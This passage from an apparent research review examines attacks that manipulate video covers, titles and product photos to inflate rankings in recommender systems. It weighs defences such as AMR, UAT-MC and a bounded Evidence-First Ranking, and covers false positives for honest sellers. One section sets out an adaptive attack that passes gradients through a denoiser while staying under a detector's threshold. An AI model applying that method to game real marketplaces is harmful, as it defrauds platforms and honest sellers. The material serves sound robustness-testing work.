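In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested AMR and UAT-MC against REAP, their attack that uses captions, stickers and hashtags against short-video recommenders. The base recommender uses frames from the video, its cover and its title. Gain is the average rise in rank among the targeted users, in percentage points of the catalogue. Cold recall is the share of test cases in which the right new video appears in the user's top 100.

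| Defence | NDCG@10 | Cold recall | REAP gain | Users with the video in their top 500, after REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | 12.8% |
| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 0.1418 | 16.5 | 3.4% |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 0.1485 | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| Training on REAP-style edits | 0.0409 | 0.1135 | 16.4 | 3.7% |
| Frames only | 0.0210 | 0.1697 | 0.0 | 2.9% |

UAT-MC removed a little under half of the gain and cost 13% of NDCG@10. AMR removed nearly all of it and cost 36%.

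AMR probably succeeded by learning to ignore the cover and title. Its accuracy and cold recall lie between those of the undefended recommender and the one that uses only frames. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of a video's footage with footage popular among the target users, the video rose by 24.6 points under AMR and 23.6 with frames only, but only 9.8 without a defence.

AMR and UAT-MC gave no protection in a further test with keywords and fonts that the training edits hadn't included. REAP gained 18.9 and 19.5 points against them, compared with 17.9 and 18.5 against two undefended recommenders. The results table doesn't show which base recommender or training budget was used for the two defences. On a recommender without the video frames, Wang and colleagues had to use a training budget of 0.02 instead of 0.1 to preserve accuracy. Neither defence did much there even against ordinary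 REAP edits, which gained 30.4 and 30.2 points, compared with 32.0 without a defence. If the test with new keywords and fonts used these weakly trained versions, the weak training explains the result better than the unfamiliar edits do.

### Capping what the cover and title can add

In the frames-only row, the recommender ranks new videos better than it does with frames, cover and title together, but it does badly on videos that already have interactions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), which keeps the existing recommender for established videos and scores new ones mainly from their content.

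EFR takes 16 frames from the whole video, blurs out any text, and weights each frame by its share of the running time. A small network turns the weighted average into a vector $\hat z_i$ of length 1. The cover and title can add only a limited correction:

$$z_i = \hat z_i + \gamma\, a\, r, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1, \quad \lVert r\rVert \le 1 .$$

The vector $r$ comes from the cover and title. The number $a$ is meant to be small when they match nothing in the frames. The platform chooses $\gamma$. A user's score for the video is $h_u^{T}z_i$, where the user vector $h_u$ also has length 1, so the distance from the frames-only score is

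$$\big|h_u^{T}z_i - h_u^{T}\hat z_i\big| = \gamma\,a\,\big|h_u^{T}r\big| \le \gamma\,\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert \le \gamma .$$

The bound covers every possible caption, sticker and title, and it doesn't depend on how well $a$ works. If the frames give a score of 0.30 and $\gamma$ is 0.02, the final score must lie between 0.28 and 0.32. An edit can therefore raise a score by up to $2\gamma$ if the original cover lowered it by the full $\gamma$.

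The platform turns this into a limit on rank by giving the video its highest possible score, $h_u^{T}\hat z_i + \gamma$, and counting the items that still score higher. Suppose a video ranks 4,000th of 20,000 for a user, and 1,000 items score between its present score and that maximum. No cover can lift it above 3,000th, a gain of 5 percentage points. The average of this limit over users is the certified gain, an upper limit on the average gain from any edit of the cover and title.

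Different models score new and established videos, so EFR merges the two groups by each video's percentile in its own model's ranking. This preserves the order of the established videos, and the limit on rank also holds in the merged list.

| $\gamma$ | NDCG@10 | Cold recall | REAP gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | none |
| 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
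| 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 | 23.4 | 38.8 |

At $\gamma = 0.02$, EFR cut REAP's gain by 81%, raised cold recall by half and lowered NDCG@10 by 4%. However, Wang and colleagues had fixed $\gamma$ at 0.1 before seeing any results. At that setting, EFR cut REAP's gain by only 40%, about as much as UAT-MC did, but with a smaller loss of accuracy. Setting $\gamma = 0$, which ignores covers and titles completely, gave almost the same cold recall as the best setting and left REAP nothing to exploit, so a platform could reasonably choose it.

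The improvement in cold recall may not carry over to other data. On a second, smaller video dataset, EFR at 0.02 cut the gain from 31.6 to 5.0 but left cold recall unchanged.

### When the photo is the only evidence

EFR's bound assumes that the video stays the same. Splicing popular footage into 5% of a video's running time raised the video by 3.4 points, and replacing half of the running time raised it by 23.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a recommender should respond to such a change because the video now has different content. They treat stolen footage as a separate problem, and they didn't test small pixel perturbations of the frames. For videos whose frames carry little information, such as static slideshows, they suggest a larger $\gamma$, which weakens the guarantee.

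Product photos pose a harder problem than video covers, which a platform can check against the footage viewers watch. A new pair of sandals on a marketplace may have only a photo and a description, both supplied by the seller. If the platform sets $\gamma$ to 0, it has nothing left to rank the sandals by.

A shop could still cap the photo's contribution to the score, which would limit how far a new item can climb past established products. The cap would do little among new items, which may differ only in their photos and descriptions, so an attacker could still outrank all the new items from honest sellers. Extra photos help only if someone other than the seller takes or checks them. The shop could also use customers' photos or return records, but these don't exist when the item first goes on sale.

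### Adapting the attack to the defence

A tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence and should put it inside the attack. For the system of Yin and colleagues, let $T$ be the denoiser, $s$ the recommender's score for a photo and $d$ the detector's distance between a photo and its redrawn version. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ s\big(T(X+\delta)\big) - c\,\max\big(0,\ d(X+\delta) - 0.2\big) .$$

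The tester computes the gradient through the denoiser, and the second term keeps the photo under the detector's threshold. The tester tries several values of $c$, because a small value produces photos that the detector flags and a large one may leave the item's rank unchanged. The tester also averages the gradient over many draws of the random resizing, as Athalye and colleagues do for other transformations. Liu and Larson similarly warn that an attacker can get past any filter that screens uploads by writing a new loss, if the attacker knows how the filter works.

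For AMR, UAT-MC and the adversarially trained extractors that Anelli and colleagues tested, the tester recomputes the gradient on the defended model and attacks the photo through the extractor. For EFR, the attack has to target the footage, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The attack also needs more steps and restarts, because a defence can make the gradient less useful without making the model safe. After training MMGCN on Sports with a budget of 2.5%, Xian and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, which raised the hit rate by 51% at a budget of 7.5% but only 45% at 10%. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the best attack can't get weaker, and FGSM must have missed a stronger one at 10%. A tester can catch this by starting the attack at each new budget from the best result at the previous one, and by adding steps and random starts until the result stops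 improving. A tester can also try photos made to attack the undefended recommender. If they do better than the adapted attack, the adapted attack has failed.

The defended model also needs its own clean baseline. On Sports, UAT-MC changed MMGCN's hit rate for the unpopular items from 0.024% to 0.034% before any attack, and PGD then raised it to 0.041%, which is only about 15 of 35,598 users. That final rate is 19% above the defended baseline and about 70% above the original recommender's. A report should give all four hit rates, with and without the defence and with and without the attack.

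### Measuring harm to honest sellers

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest sellers. Yin and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.6% on Amazon Men at a budget of 16, using a test set in which about half of the photos were attacked. On a real marketplace, the share of attacked photos would be far lower. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are attacks and the detector is right 95% of the time on both attacked and clean photos. It would catch 95 attacks but also flag 4,995 clean photos, so 98% of the photos it flags would be clean.

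A defence can also lower the scores of honestly edited items without flagging anyone. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their recommender not to raise a score after an edit. This turned REAP's average gain on the unfamiliar edits into a loss of 22.7 points, but it also lowered a video's score by 39.6 points when an honest creator merely repeated the title on the cover. The model had learned to lower the score of anything that looked edited. Penalizing falls as well as rises during training reduced this drop to 6.7 points. The two undefended recommenders already lowered the score for the same honest edit, by 8.5 and 10.3 points, so the harm from a defence has to be measured against that baseline rather than zero.

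This was the only honest edit they tested. For product photos, a tester could brighten the picture, crop it, replace a cluttered background with a plain one, or upload a sharper photo of the same item, then record how the item's rank changes with and without the defence. The tester should report results for new and established items separately, because a loss that affects only new items may not show up in overall accuracy.
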